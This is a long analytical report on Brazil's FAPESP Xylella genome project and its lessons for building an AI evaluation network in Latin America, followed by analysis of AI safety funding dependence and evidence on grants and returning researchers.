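### Laboratories, people and dollars

Published counts of the laboratories differ slightly. The 30 laboratories from the call, the two training laboratories, Simpson's and the bioinformatics centre make 34. Osada and Costa give this number, and it appears on the slides of Perez (2022), in *Genoma 20+2*. Andrade and Tunes give 35. Some later accounts mention 54, which was the network's size in 2000, after it had started other genomes.

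FAPESP's writers count 191 to 193 researchers. Osada and Costa count 207, made up of 171 team members and 36 coordinators. Only 116 to 119 people signed the *Nature* paper, depending on the account.

FAPESP spent about $12 million. The growers contributed $400,000 according to Andrade and to Toledo (2022), in *How the FAPESP Genome Project advanced genomics and molecular biology*, or $650,000 according to Pesquisa FAPESP and Tunes. With the smaller figure, the total is about $12.4 million, or about $365,000 per laboratory. The Economist reported that the project came in $2 million below its $15 million budget, which implies a similar total of $13 million.

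### How inexperienced were they?

Osada and Costa read the participants' CVs and found that most had done at least part of a doctorate or a postdoctoral fellowship abroad in molecular biology, and that most had worked on DNA sequencing, though with a different method. All the heads of laboratories had experience analysing genetic maps. The organisers, however, liked to describe the participants as beginners, and Simpson joked that no other genome project in the world had started so badly prepared.

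Both descriptions can be roughly right, because none of the biologists had sequenced a whole genome, but most knew how to run a laboratory and had handled DNA before. In Pesquisa FAPESP's interview *No cenário aberto, o desafio é escolher bem os próximos passos* (2000), Perez said that the project had depended on 35 years of training scientists in Brazil. In three years, FAPESP turned people who were already capable biologists into genome scientists.

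Participants also learned different things. Osada and Costa found that women made up 47% of the project but headed only 11 of the 36 teams, and that the core group of 18 organisers and advisers was entirely male. Women more often prepared samples and ran the machines, while men more often analysed the results and made the decisions. The study included only ten interviews, too few to establish exactly how far this division went. But the division makes the headcount a poor measure of how many people could have led the next project.

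### Opposition and an expensive sequence

Many scientists in São Paulo opposed the project. Some thought sequencing was not science. Others asked Perez what he would do with the genome once he had it, or feared he would spend the foundation's whole budget on the project. Reinach later attributed the opposition to older researchers who resisted change, but he had won the argument and may not be a reliable judge of his opponents' motives.

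The fear about the budget was exaggerated. From 1997 to 2003 FAPESP spent $39 million on 20 genome projects, never more than 2.4% of its budget. The doubts about the sequence itself were more reasonable. Steven Lindow, a microbiologist at Berkeley, recalled in Nature's *How Latin America's genomics revolution began* (2023) that he had thought the project could be worthwhile but was "hideously expensive". He later concluded that it had changed his field. But sequencing soon became far cheaper, so São Paulo should have waited if it had only wanted to know the sequence of *Xylella*. A Mexican project that finished in 2006 sequenced a soil bacterium on a grant of $2 million, and Zamunér and colleagues (2025) sequenced 758 genomes of another citrus bacterium for a single paper.

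The genome also may not have helped the orange growers much. *From rags to riches* (2000), an outside review, predicted that the data would improve control of the disease, but in 2009 the disease still affected 35% of groves. It is no longer a serious problem in the state, which de Souza, in *Genômica de Patógenos*, attributes to replanting with certified healthy trees and pruning branches at the first symptoms. She gives some credit for these measures to a follow-up project on how the bacterium causes disease, although growers don't need to know the bacterium's genes to prune a sick branch.

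### What the network did next

FAPESP's main purpose was to build capacity, and the best evidence that it succeeded is that the network next sequenced *Xanthomonas citri*, the bacterium that causes citrus canker.

| | *Xylella* | *Xanthomonas* |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of DNA letters | 2.7 million | 5.4 million |
| Laboratories | 34 | 13 |
| Months | 27 | 14 |
| Pairs per laboratory per month | 2,900 | 29,700 |

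Output per laboratory rose about tenfold. Some of the gain did not come from skill, since the second project did not have to wait for machines to arrive and could leave out the weaker laboratories. But the group sequenced a genome twice the size in half the time, which it would not have done if it had learned little.

Other projects followed quickly. The Ludwig Institute paid half the cost of a $10 million project on genes active in human cancers. The US Department of Agriculture paid the network to sequence a strain of *Xylella* that was killing Californian grapevines. A sugarcane project brought in laboratories from other states, some of which did not own a computer until FAPESP bought them one. In 2000 the federal government copied the model by setting up a national network of 25 laboratories.

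FAPESP set up a virus network along the same lines, which allows something close to a difference-in-differences test. *Boosting Virology in Brazil* (Pardini, Jamal and colleagues, 2008) compared virology papers from São Paulo with those from Rio de Janeiro, which had more virologists and no such network. The two states' output grew at the same rate until the money arrived in 2001, and then São Paulo's grew much faster. But other biomedical research in São Paulo, which the network did not fund, grew in a similar way, so something else in the state may have caused much of the increase. People who ran the network also helped write the paper.

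Participants founded at least three companies. Alellyx worked on plant genes, CanaVialis bred sugarcane and Scylla wrote software. Monsanto, the American seed company, bought the first two in 2008 for $290 million. The sale was good for the investors and suggested that the science had commercial value, but it also let a foreign company decide what the two firms worked on.

The pandemic showed that Brazil's sequencing skills had survived but were not enough on their own. In February 2020 Brazilian scientists sequenced the coronavirus within two days of the country's first confirmed case, while other countries took two weeks on average, according to FAPESP's president. Later that year the gamma variant emerged, probably in Manaus, but scientists in Japan detected it first. Jorge Kalil Filho, an immunologist at the University of São Paulo, told a FAPESP workshop that Brazil had the technology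 but not the investment to sequence enough samples. Large-scale sequencing began in May 2021, and by late 2022 Brazil had shared about 183,000 coronavirus genomes but only 281 dengue genomes.

Federal science spending fell from 14 billion reais in 2015 to 4.4 billion in 2021, and Reinach and Setubal say that Brazil has too few permanent posts to keep the people it trains. ONSA was never designed to provide permanent posts. Perez admitted in 2000 that no written agreement bound its 54 laboratories together. In *Coordinated, network-based research as a strategic component of science in Brazil*, Simpson, Camargo and colleagues (2004) saw this as an advantage because a funder can drop a network that has run out of ideas without closing an institute, but the same arrangement also lets a funder drop a network that is still needed.

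### What made it work

Nobody can say with much confidence how much each factor contributed to the project's success, because no other state ran the same project without, for example, the foreign advisers or the training laboratories. The order in which the organisers made their decisions provides a little evidence.

The organisers settled on a shared project before they chose the bacterium, and they nearly chose *Thiobacillus*, which would have taught the laboratories the same techniques. Choosing a disease of oranges brought in the growers, helped to justify the spending to taxpayers, and gave the project a subject that mattered abroad but that nobody there had taken up. Mark Harvey, a British sociologist who studied the network, thought this choice of neglected subjects was the main lesson, in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brazilian model*. Harvey and McMeekin (2005) went further in *Brazilian genomics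 and bioinformatics*, arguing that Brazil had opened a path of its own and was not merely catching up. That seems right about the subjects, but less so about the organisation, which Harvey himself traced to a European network that had sequenced yeast. Some neglected local problems also have no wealthy industry with a stake in them, such as Chagas disease, a parasitic infection of the rural poor.

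Secure public money was probably essential. Since the 1960s, state law has guaranteed FAPESP a fixed share of the state's taxes, first 0.5% and later 1%, and protected it from political interference. The Economist noted that other Brazilian states had similar laws and routinely ignored them. A foundation that had to renegotiate its budget each year could hardly have promised 34 laboratories two years of support for a project many of their colleagues thought pointless.

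The fixed goal made it easy to divide the work and see who was falling behind. The equipment gave people who did not care about *Xylella* a reason to join. Marco Antonio Zago, a specialist in blood diseases, thought it strange to be invited to work on a bacterium that infects orange trees, until one of his doctoral students persuaded him that the laboratory would gain technically. He went on to the cancer project and later became FAPESP's president. The Mexican project made the same bargain explicit by giving each laboratory a sequencer to use as it liked, in return for enough DNA sequence to cover the machine's cost.

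### Could AI evaluation copy it?

A shared project to evaluate AI models could use much of this design. Suppose a foundation chose 30 university groups and divided the work into 60 sets of tests, each covering one ability or one kind of harmful behaviour. Two groups would run each set independently, so each group would run four. This duplication would serve roughly the same purpose as the overlapping fragments in the genome project. Where two groups got different results from the same model, a pair of more experienced groups would find out why, and the original two would learn from the explanation.

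The most useful part of the project to copy would be its choice of people. FAPESP recruited laboratory heads who already had salaries and students, whereas AI safety programmes in Latin America and Africa mostly recruit beginners and then run short of supervisors. Universities in Brazil, India and South Africa employ professors of machine learning, statistics and computer security who have never worked on AI safety. A grant with computing power and a research assistant might interest some of them, as a sequencer interested Zago. Groups to train them would be harder to find in Latin America, so foreign evaluators might have to do the training at first, and would need to visit for longer than the advisers did in São Paulo.

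The fixed goal is the hardest part to copy. *Xylella* had the same genome in 2000 as in 1997. In 27 months an AI company replaces its leading model several times, and a careful report on a model that nobody uses any more has little value to a government. Three changes would help:

- **Shorter rounds.** A round of about six months would produce results while people still used the models.
- **Choosing the models last.** Brazil's national genome network invited laboratories to apply before it had picked a bacterium. An evaluation network could likewise train its groups first and choose the models a few weeks before testing.
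- **Studying the method as well as the model.** If 30 groups test the same open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep unchanged, the spread in their results shows how far one should trust a single group's evaluation. That would remain useful after the model was obsolete, although not for ever, because tests also become too easy.

None of these would give the project an endpoint as clear as the one in São Paulo, where everybody could agree that the genome was complete when the last gap closed. A model that fails a test of some dangerous ability may pass when another group tries with better tools. A project without a clear endpoint is harder to defend to sceptical colleagues and unlikely to attract the publicity that helped FAPESP raise money for the next genomes.

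Another difference is that a genome remains just as useful after scientists publish it, but developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and its later scores then mean little. An evaluation network would therefore have to keep some of its tests secret among perhaps 200 people at 30 universities. A smaller problem is that rented computing time leaves no equipment behind, whereas the sequencers stayed in the laboratories and helped their owners win other grants. It may therefore be worth buying some machines even where renting is cheaper.

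It should be possible to find a subject that matters abroad but that nobody there has taken up, and tests in Portuguese are an obvious candidate. It would be a good sign if a foreign AI company or safety institute paid for the results, as the US Department of Agriculture paid for sequencing the grapevine strain.

The source of funding also matters. Simpson and colleagues advised that large coordinated projects should take no more than 5 to 10% of research funds, and Perez warned against funding only projects of this kind. For FAPESP, another $12 million project would be well within that limit. AI safety in Latin America depends mostly on foreign philanthropy, whose known grants there are far smaller. A $12 million project funded by philanthropy would absorb nearly everything else in the field, and the field would collapse if the project failed.

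A pilot of ten groups, each with one full-time researcher, would be safer. At the $3,000 a month that organisers in Buenos Aires budget for a senior post, it would cost $360,000 a year, excluding computing. That is about what FAPESP and the growers spent on a single laboratory. The groups could complete two rounds in that year. If the second round went much faster than the first and the groups agreed more closely, there would be a good case for asking a public foundation to pay for thirty groups.

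## What happens when a field depends on a few funders

The ten-group pilot would cost $360,000 a year, which is more than most AI safety groups in Latin America have ever received. Nearly all of their funding has come from abroad, most of it from one American funder.

### Who pays in Latin America

The June 2026 survey of the region estimated that Coefficient Giving, the main funder, had spent roughly $800,000 there on building safety capacity. Its own grant pages, most of which still carry its old name, Open Philanthropy, give a higher total. Manifund, the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds also support programmes.

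| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp (two grants) | $953,662 | Camps for Brazilian students |
| ITAM fellowship | $390,155 | Eight-week programme in Mexico City |
| AISAR | $77,000 | Research fellowship in Buenos Aires |
| **Programmes in the region** | **$1,420,817** | |
| Carreras con Impacto | $189,000 | Courses and mentoring in Spanish |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (two grants) | $322,510 | Policy research and a website on AI risk |
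| **With Spanish-language work** | **$1,932,327** | |

Whether the Mexican grant belongs in the regional total is debatable. Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as a global research programme, and *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* offered fellows time with AI researchers visiting Mexico City, so some of the money paid for people who soon went home. Without the grant, the total is still $1.03 million.

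The Spanish-language grants are harder to assign to one region. Open Philanthropy supported Carreras con Impacto's courses on catastrophic risks, which are for anyone who reads Spanish. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024) describes a grant to the observatory of that name, which is based in Spain, for a website that anyone can use. The observatory's other grant, from Open Philanthropy, covers policy work in both the European Union and Latin America.

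Some money is missing from both totals. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* records $7.5 million in grants to individuals between 2022 and 2025 but does not list the recipients' countries. If Latin Americans received 5% of that money, each total would rise by about $374,000.

With the higher regional total, Redwood Research's $36 million grant is about 25 times what the funder has given in Latin America, instead of 45 times. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving*, MATS's advertisement for a fellowship with the team. All the known grants to programmes in Latin America still add up to less than 1% of that.

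About 95% of the $1.42 million went to Condor Camp and the Mexican fellowship, both of which have closed. BAISH, the largest community still operating, has received much less. It lists $60,500 from four foreign funders, including $12,500 from Coefficient Giving and $15,000 from BlueDot Impact. BlueDot Impact has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Open Philanthropy's grants database, so about 45% of the money on BAISH's list comes directly or indirectly from Coefficient Giving. Including the AISAR grant raises the share to 76%.

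The region's science councils have no identifiable budget for AI safety, but they pay for some safety research under other names. Argentina's council, CONICET, lists a doctoral student in Buenos Aires, under natural language processing, who works on safer AI models that can estimate how confident they should be in an answer (CONICET's *Internal doctoral fellowship*). Other students could seek funding the same way, but they would have to compete with applicants from every other area of computer science.

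A dedicated public budget does not have to be large. Canada's government funded ten safety projects in 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Each received $100,000 for a year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers.

### What short grants cannot pay for

BAISH's contracts do not let it spend its grants on salaries. At the $3,000 a month it budgets for a senior post, $60,500 would otherwise pay one person for 20 months. Funders' rules like this are understandable, because spending on food and room hire stops when a grant ends, whereas an employee expects to keep being paid, and Argentine law generally entitles dismissed employees to severance pay. But the rules leave the volunteers to carry the risk.

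Permission to pay salaries would not be enough if the grants stayed short. BAISH is asking donors for $27,000 to cover one and a half senior posts for six months. A university lecturer with a permanent job would have to be very committed, or willing to take a big risk, to leave it for a six-month contract. People between jobs are the most likely to accept, and they may be excellent, but they will probably keep looking for a more secure job.

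Researchers also need money between grants. One in Buenos Aires asked donors on Manifund for $1,500 a month, including $500 for rent, to cover two months of interviewing for jobs and preparing a proposal for Open Philanthropy. AISAR's stipend of $600 a month would cover only 40% of that, so it suits students who live with their parents better than researchers who support themselves. In Brazil, $10,000 paid for part of a prototype of a platform that matches researchers with mentors, and the project then had to seek the rest of the money on Manifund.

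Even short funding gaps can end careers. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories at American universities that had a single major grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Using tax records and a difference-in-differences design, they found that when a grant's renewal came more than 30 days late, staff became about three percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a 40% increase. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently. The universities could sometimes help their laboratories for a few months, but a volunteer group with one grant has no such protection.

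### Small grants after the Soviet collapse

Outside grants can achieve a great deal when public money disappears. The best evidence is *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), a study of emergency grants to scientists after the Soviet Union broke up. Many laboratories had lost their supplies, and some scientists earned $7 a month or nothing. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years. His foundation gave $500, roughly a year's salary, to each of more than 28,000 scientists, or about $14 million in total.

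The foundation wanted to pay quickly, so it used a simple rule. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three papers in listed journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions, such as a low income. Ganguli could therefore compare scientists who barely qualified with those who barely missed. A hackathon could make a similar comparison by following the applicants it narrowly rejected.

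A scientist with two papers may differ a good deal from one with three, so Ganguli used the date of the earliest paper instead of the number of papers. Suppose two physicists in Moscow each published two papers in 1992 and had one earlier paper. The one whose earlier paper came out in 1988 qualified and the one whose paper came out in 1987 did not, though they are otherwise very similar.

Not everyone who qualified applied, and errors in matching names made some scientists below the cutoff look like recipients. The calculation therefore divides the jump in output at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of having a grant, for the same reason the hackathon example divided by the number who attended.

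Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff, made them more likely to stay in science, and had lasting effects. An earlier draft of the study found that the grants kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and grants. The study's weak point is that it counted scientists as having left science if they kept working but published nothing in an indexed journal.

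Research grants usually have much smaller effects than Soros's $500, which made more difference because other money was scarce. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants just above and below the NIH's funding line and found that a grant raised publications by only about 7%, probably because most rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

Studies of competitive public research grants in South America also found benefits. In *Money for Science?*, Chudnovsky, López, Rossi and Ubfal (2008) compared Argentine researchers who won grants from the national research fund, FONCYT, with researchers whose projects passed the quality review but went unfunded because money ran short. The winners later published more, and young researchers benefited most. In Chile, Benavente, Crespi and colleagues (2012) compared applicants on either side of the national research fund's cutoff and found that grants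 led to more papers but not more citations. Together, these results suggest that ordinary public grants are worth having, especially early in a career, although they may not improve the quality of the work.

According to Gwynne, in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*, Soros cut the foundation back after just over three years because he meant its support for the region's science to be temporary. He had hoped that other donors would follow with lasting grants, but they had not. In a 2002 review of foreign support for Russian science, Irina Dezhina and Loren Graham date Russian science's "traumatic period" to 1992–1999, so Soros began to withdraw about halfway through it.

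### Three shocks since 2022

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, not in 2023 as the regional survey states. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had opened in February 2022 with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by September, and that its whole team resigned on 10 November and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

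The Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, an Indian charity that had expected several years of FTX money to educate gifted children online, told Devex that it learned of the collapse from an internet forum. Five months later, The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described some grantees with no money and others who had been paid but feared having to return it. That fear was reasonable, as Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several organisations in the field, later agreed to return about $26.8 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

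The shock also affected groups that had never received FTX money. Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most new grants of the kind safety groups relied on, and other funders became slower and more cautious. One Brazilian organiser, who had talked to dozens of groups in poorer countries, thought experimental projects there suffered most. Some received money a few months later, but by then their organisers had moved on. Many young people in these countries help pay their families' bills and cannot wait long for a grant.

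A smaller scare followed in 2025, when Apart Research, which runs the hackathons that Latin American groups host, warned that its funding would end in June. It raised $135,000 on Manifund, $100,000 of it through one person, Richard Ngo. Apart survived and held its 17-site hackathon a year later.

Government funders can withdraw just as suddenly. On 1 May 2025 the NIH announced that it would stop issuing grants in which an American institution passes part of the money to a foreign partner, until it had a better way to track these payments. The announcement came during much wider cuts; The Insider counts about 4,000 cancelled NIH projects. South Africa was especially exposed because so much of its HIV and tuberculosis research relied on American money. The health organisations Treatment Action Group and Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that the cuts threatened 39 research sites there.

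The NIH has since designed a replacement in which each foreign partner receives its own award, linked to the American one. This makes the money easier to track, but a small African laboratory now has to handle the paperwork of a US federal grant itself. In July 2025 South Africa's Treasury promised 132 million rand a year for three years, and the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, promised 100 million rand each. The total is about $33 million, well short of what the country stood to lose. South Africa could distribute the money through its existing Medical Research Council, but no country in Latin America has a comparable body for AI safety.

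Local public money can disappear too. After Javier Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023, federal spending on science fell by about a third in real terms within a year. The agency that runs FONCYT largely stopped making new grants, so the competition that had helped young researchers in Chudnovsky's study was no longer much use. The 2026 budget law then repealed a target of raising public science spending to 1% of GDP by 2032.

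Argentine safety groups had no dedicated public budget to lose, but the cuts make it harder for them to find supervisors. Computer scientists who might have supervised now have more reason to emigrate or join a company. Grants in dollars might keep some of them, as Soros's $500 grants did, but the amounts would have to be larger because $500 covers only a month's rent in Buenos Aires. Even AISAR's modest stipend comes to $7,200 over a year, about 14 times Soros's grant before adjusting for inflation.

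### Does foreign money damage local trust?

Some people in Latin America worry that foreign money makes local money harder to get. If American philanthropists pay for almost every safety programme in a country, its universities and ministries may see the programmes as branches of a foreign movement and stay away. After the FTX scandal, professors in Brazil, India and Mexico reportedly warned students that AI safety was like a doomsday cult. This evidence is anecdotal, and the professors objected to the ideas as well as the money, so local funding would not have fully satisfied them.

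The Russian state was suspicious of Soros's foundation even though its grants saved thousands of scientific careers. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had distributed money from the top down, in block grants to institutes. *Science in the New Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes heavy pressure to change this system, much of it from abroad. Soros's grants went directly to individual scientists, which helped those whose institutes could not pay them but also bypassed the institutes' directors. In 1995 a leaked report from Russia's counter-intelligence service accused his foundation and other American organisations of gathering intelligence. Twenty years later Russia banned his charities.

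The obvious reply to distrust of foreign money is that hardly any programmes would exist without that money. No science council in the region offered to pay for Condor Camp or AISAR, and a student group that turned down an American grant on principle would not receive a Brazilian one instead. This seems a decisive argument for accepting foreign money in a field's first few years. It is a weaker argument for relying on the same funders indefinitely, since Soros's experience suggests that local and other donors do not take over just because somebody has shown that grants work.

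The order in which money arrives may matter more than which country it comes from. In São Paulo, the state paid for the first genome and the US Department of Agriculture became a customer later, so nobody could reasonably have called the network an American project. Even a small public contribution, such as a professor's salary or a university office, could give a safety group some of the same protection against being seen as a foreign project. Whether foreign funders also influence which questions researchers study is a separate issue, and local officials could overestimate or underestimate that influence.

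### Three remedies

Several donors are safer than one only if they are unlikely to withdraw together. Suppose a group has three equal donors, and each has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

If there is also a 5% chance of a crisis that makes all three funders withdraw, the group's chance of losing all its funding is at least 5%, or 50 times as high. FTX's collapse was this kind of crisis, because the remaining funders shared its social circle and some of the damage to its reputation.

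The newer sources of money do not fully solve this problem. Coefficient Giving says that more than 20 other philanthropists may fund strong applications it recommends. That should bring in more money, but one organisation's staff still decide which applications the others hear about. Much of the wealth that safety groups hope to receive next is in Anthropic and OpenAI shares, so a fall in the value of AI companies could make many donors poorer at once.

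Funding from Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals would also leave Latin America dependent on Coefficient Giving. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) advertised a call for projects that help people enter the field. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) described another call, worth $10–30 million, for work on AI and human wellbeing, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. Even $10 million is seven times the known grants to programmes in Latin America, although applicants from anywhere could compete for it.

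Multi-year core grants, which an organisation can spend on whatever it needs, would do more to solve the staffing problem. Coefficient Giving already makes such grants, including $25.6 million to BlueDot for general support over three years. BAISH's larger plan, with two and a half senior posts, would cost $90,000 a year, or $270,000 over three years, which is less than Condor Camp's first grant. A long grant still depends on one donor keeping its promise, as the Indian charity discovered, so it is better for the donor to pay a large part of it in advance.

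Matched funding, in which a foreign donor adds money to a public contribution, gives a government some ownership of the programme and its officials a reason to defend it. But a strict match makes a public cut worse. If a donor gives one dollar for every public dollar, a $100,000 government cut costs the programme $200,000. In Argentina, a strict match would have removed the foreign money just when researchers needed it most. A donor could instead promise a fixed minimum and match anything the government adds.

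Matching therefore looks more promising in São Paulo, where state law protects FAPESP's income, than in Buenos Aires, where a core grant should probably come first. Funders could also agree on how to end their support. When Open Philanthropy stopped funding the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, it gave an "exit grant" of $1.87 million to cover about a year of operations. A year's salaries for a group with BAISH's planned staff would cost $90,000.

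## Researchers who leave, return or help from abroad

Even with a three-year grant, a safety group in Buenos Aires could not match salaries in London or Berkeley. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on skilled emigration, reports that top academic achievers from five countries earned $35,000 to $79,000 a year more after moving abroad. Some of the people Latin American programmes train will therefore leave, and several already have. How much their countries lose depends on how many return and how much the others can help from abroad.

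### African HIV researchers who went home

The most detailed evidence on researchers who return concerns HIV research in Africa. In 1988 the NIH's Fogarty International Center began a programme to train researchers from countries with severe AIDS epidemics. Professors at American universities applied for five-year grants of about $500,000 a year, which they used mainly to bring trainees over for master's degrees and doctorates. Gerald Keusch, a former director of the centre, described this as a move away from "parachute" research, in which foreign scientists fly in, collect samples and leave. The programme used return agreements, visa restrictions and grants for restarting research to get trainees to go home. In a 2002 survey, the centre found that more than 80% had done so.

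In *Return on Returns*, Fry and Ganguli (2023) traced 426 Africans who took long courses in the United States between 1988 and 2014. Of these, 244 went on publishing from their home countries, most of them in Kenya, Uganda or Zambia. If the survey's 80% return rate held for the whole period, about 340 went home, so nearly 100 must have taken jobs that did not lead to papers, for example in government.

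The returnees' own papers are poor evidence that the training worked, because the American professors chose people who seemed likely to do well. Fry and Ganguli therefore studied the returnees' colleagues. They identified 2,519 scientists who worked at an institution that received a returnee and had already published on neglected tropical diseases, which in this study include HIV. The 33,016 controls worked on the same diseases at African institutions that had no returnee. Fry and Ganguli matched the two groups on career length and on papers published in each of the five years before the return, then used difference-in-differences to compare what happened afterward. The groups' output had followed similar trends before the return.

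| Outcome for each colleague, per year | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 0.73 | +5.3% |
| Papers with a foreign co-author | 0.38 | +8.6% |
| Papers on HIV | 0.23 | +8.7% |
| Papers on other subjects | 0.50 | None detectable |
| Chance of a paper as last author | 9.8% | None detectable |
| WHO policy documents that cite the colleague | 0.07 | Increase |
| African policy documents that cite the colleague | 0.0006 | None detectable |

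The percentages are approximate because Fry and Ganguli transformed the counts in a way that gives true percentages only for large numbers, and the average scientist in their study publishes less than one paper a year. The main result is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 0.6% to 10%.

Only 1% of the colleagues wrote a paper with the returnee, so Fry and Ganguli think the returnees mainly introduced their colleagues to scientists in America. The colleagues' chance of winning an NIH grant also rose, though from a very low level. But the trainees often came from places where an American university already had a partnership, so a growing partnership could instead have produced both the returnee and the joint papers.

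In biomedical research the last author is usually the head of the laboratory, so the result for last authorship suggests that colleagues joined more projects without leading more of them. The estimate rules out an increase of more than about one percentage point. The result for African policy documents is much weaker evidence. The database contains about one such document for every 1,700 years of a scientist's work (0.0006 a year), so it probably misses most of what African ministries publish.

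Fry and Ganguli also compared the 2,519 with scientists at the same institutions who worked on other subjects, and found that papers rose by 15% and last-authored papers rose too. This comparison removes the effect of anything that helped the whole institution. But funding for AIDS research in Africa grew enormously in these years and would have helped HIV researchers whether or not a trainee came home, so the smaller estimates seem more trustworthy.

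### What each paper cost

The colleagues' gain comes to 0.039 papers each per year, or 0.19 over five years. Each returnee had about 14 colleagues in the study, which makes 2.7 extra papers per returnee. The average returnee also wrote six papers in those five years. From interviews with the American professors, Fry and Ganguli put the cost of training at about $80,000 per returnee, roughly the price of four places on the Cape Town fellowship. They divide this by all the papers:

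$80,000 ÷ (6 + 2.7) = $9,195 per paper.

This assumes that the returnees would have written none of their six papers without the programme, which is unlikely for people whom professors had picked for their promise. Counting only the colleagues' papers gives a much higher figure:

$80,000 ÷ 2.7 = about $29,600 per paper.

This estimate assumes that the training added nothing to the returnees' own output, which is too harsh. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates, if the other assumptions hold. One of those is that trainees who never published from home cost nothing. If all 426 trainees cost $80,000 each, the programme spent about $140,000 for each of the 244 who did publish, and the two estimates rise to $16,000 and $52,000. The calculation also counts a paper by two colleagues twice, which makes the cost look too low, but omits any benefit after five years.

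Fry and Ganguli compare their $9,195 per paper with an American estimate of $1.7 million, from Jacob and Lefgren's study of NIH grants. The comparison is weak, because Jacob and Lefgren counted only the papers that a grant added. A grant added one paper, 7% more than the winners would have written anyway, so they wrote about 15 in total, at roughly $110,000 of grant money each. An NIH grant also pays for the research itself, whereas the $80,000 covers only tuition, travel and living costs, and somebody else paid for the African experiments.

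The programme may well have been good value, but a funder who copies it can expect to pay tens of thousands of dollars for each extra paper by a local colleague.

### Which colleagues gain

In *Bridging the Gap*, Fry (2023) used the same programme to study who benefits most from a returnee. Colleagues with no previous connection to a leading foreign institution gained the most. The effect was also stronger at less well-connected institutions and at those where people already worked together often. This would make sense if returnees mainly provide introductions, because a professor who already has co-authors at Harvard does not need one. Batista and colleagues give the average gain in this study as 12% more papers, over twice the later estimate, so the exact size of either is uncertain.

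Ina Ganguli and Zheng Wang found a similar pattern in China's Thousand Talents programme, which recruits scientists from abroad. The returnees' colleagues wrote more papers with foreign co-authors. Fry and Ganguli report that this happened only at lower-ranked institutions, since most higher-ranked ones already had foreign contacts.

China paid far more than the Fogarty programme did. Between 2011 and 2017 the junior branch of Thousand Talents selected 3,589 scientists under 40, about 500 of whom never took up the offer. *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that recruits could expect a bonus of about $75,000 and apply for a further $154,000 to $460,000 for research. The recruits' output fell for three years after the move and then recovered, with no overall gain or loss over six years. Their new colleagues each gained about 0.6 of a paper in the long run. Ash and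 Cai's team found no sign that these colleagues received more grants, so it attributes the gain to new knowledge.

Other Chinese evidence is mixed. *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (2020) found that the programme helped leading mathematics departments hire better people, but that the mathematicians already there seem to have produced less afterwards. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, reports much larger benefits. One more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% rise in the quality of work by local scientists who had never collaborated with a returnee. This is only a correlation, and improving departments probably attract more returnees. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, with little or no effect in the life sciences.

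SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* describes a comparison between scientists who accepted the program's offer and others who turned it down, which helps show how the recruits might have done if they had stayed abroad. Those who accepted had weaker records beforehand but later published more than those who declined. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reports that the researchers credit larger teams and better access to funding, and found no such gain in mathematics or theoretical physics.

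AI safety includes both kinds of work. A returnee who evaluates models needs engineers and a large computing budget, as a chemist needs a laboratory, while one who works on alignment theory may need little more than good colleagues. In Latin America, a package like the Chinese one would be too expensive to offer researchers who evaluate models. Known grants from Coefficient Giving and its associates to programmes in the region total $1.42 million, which would have paid for two to six such packages.

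### Rules and jobs that bring people home

A cheaper way to get people back is to require them to return. Foreign students on Fulbright fellowships, which the US government sponsors, must spend two years at home after their studies before they can apply to settle in the United States. *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013) pairs 249 of these fellows with 249 foreign students who faced no such rule. Each pair came from the same doctoral programme and, where possible, had the same adviser.

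Scientists in the fellows' home countries cited each of the fellows' papers 113% more often than they cited the other students' papers. Batista and colleagues put the effect at 90%. The increase was 222% for fellows from countries outside the richest quarter of the world's countries, a group that would include most of Latin America. The gap grew with time since the doctorate, which suggests that the fellows' presence at home, and not just their choice of subject, caused it.

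But the fellows from poorer countries also published less. Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, found that living outside the United States greatly reduced research output in poorer countries and made no difference in rich ones. On average across all countries, the fellows had more citations per paper at home but fewer papers, so their total citations there were no higher than the other students'. A commentary on Kahn and MacGarvie's earlier *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* adds that Fulbright does not choose fellows at random, so they may have differed from other students from the start. Matching by adviser reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

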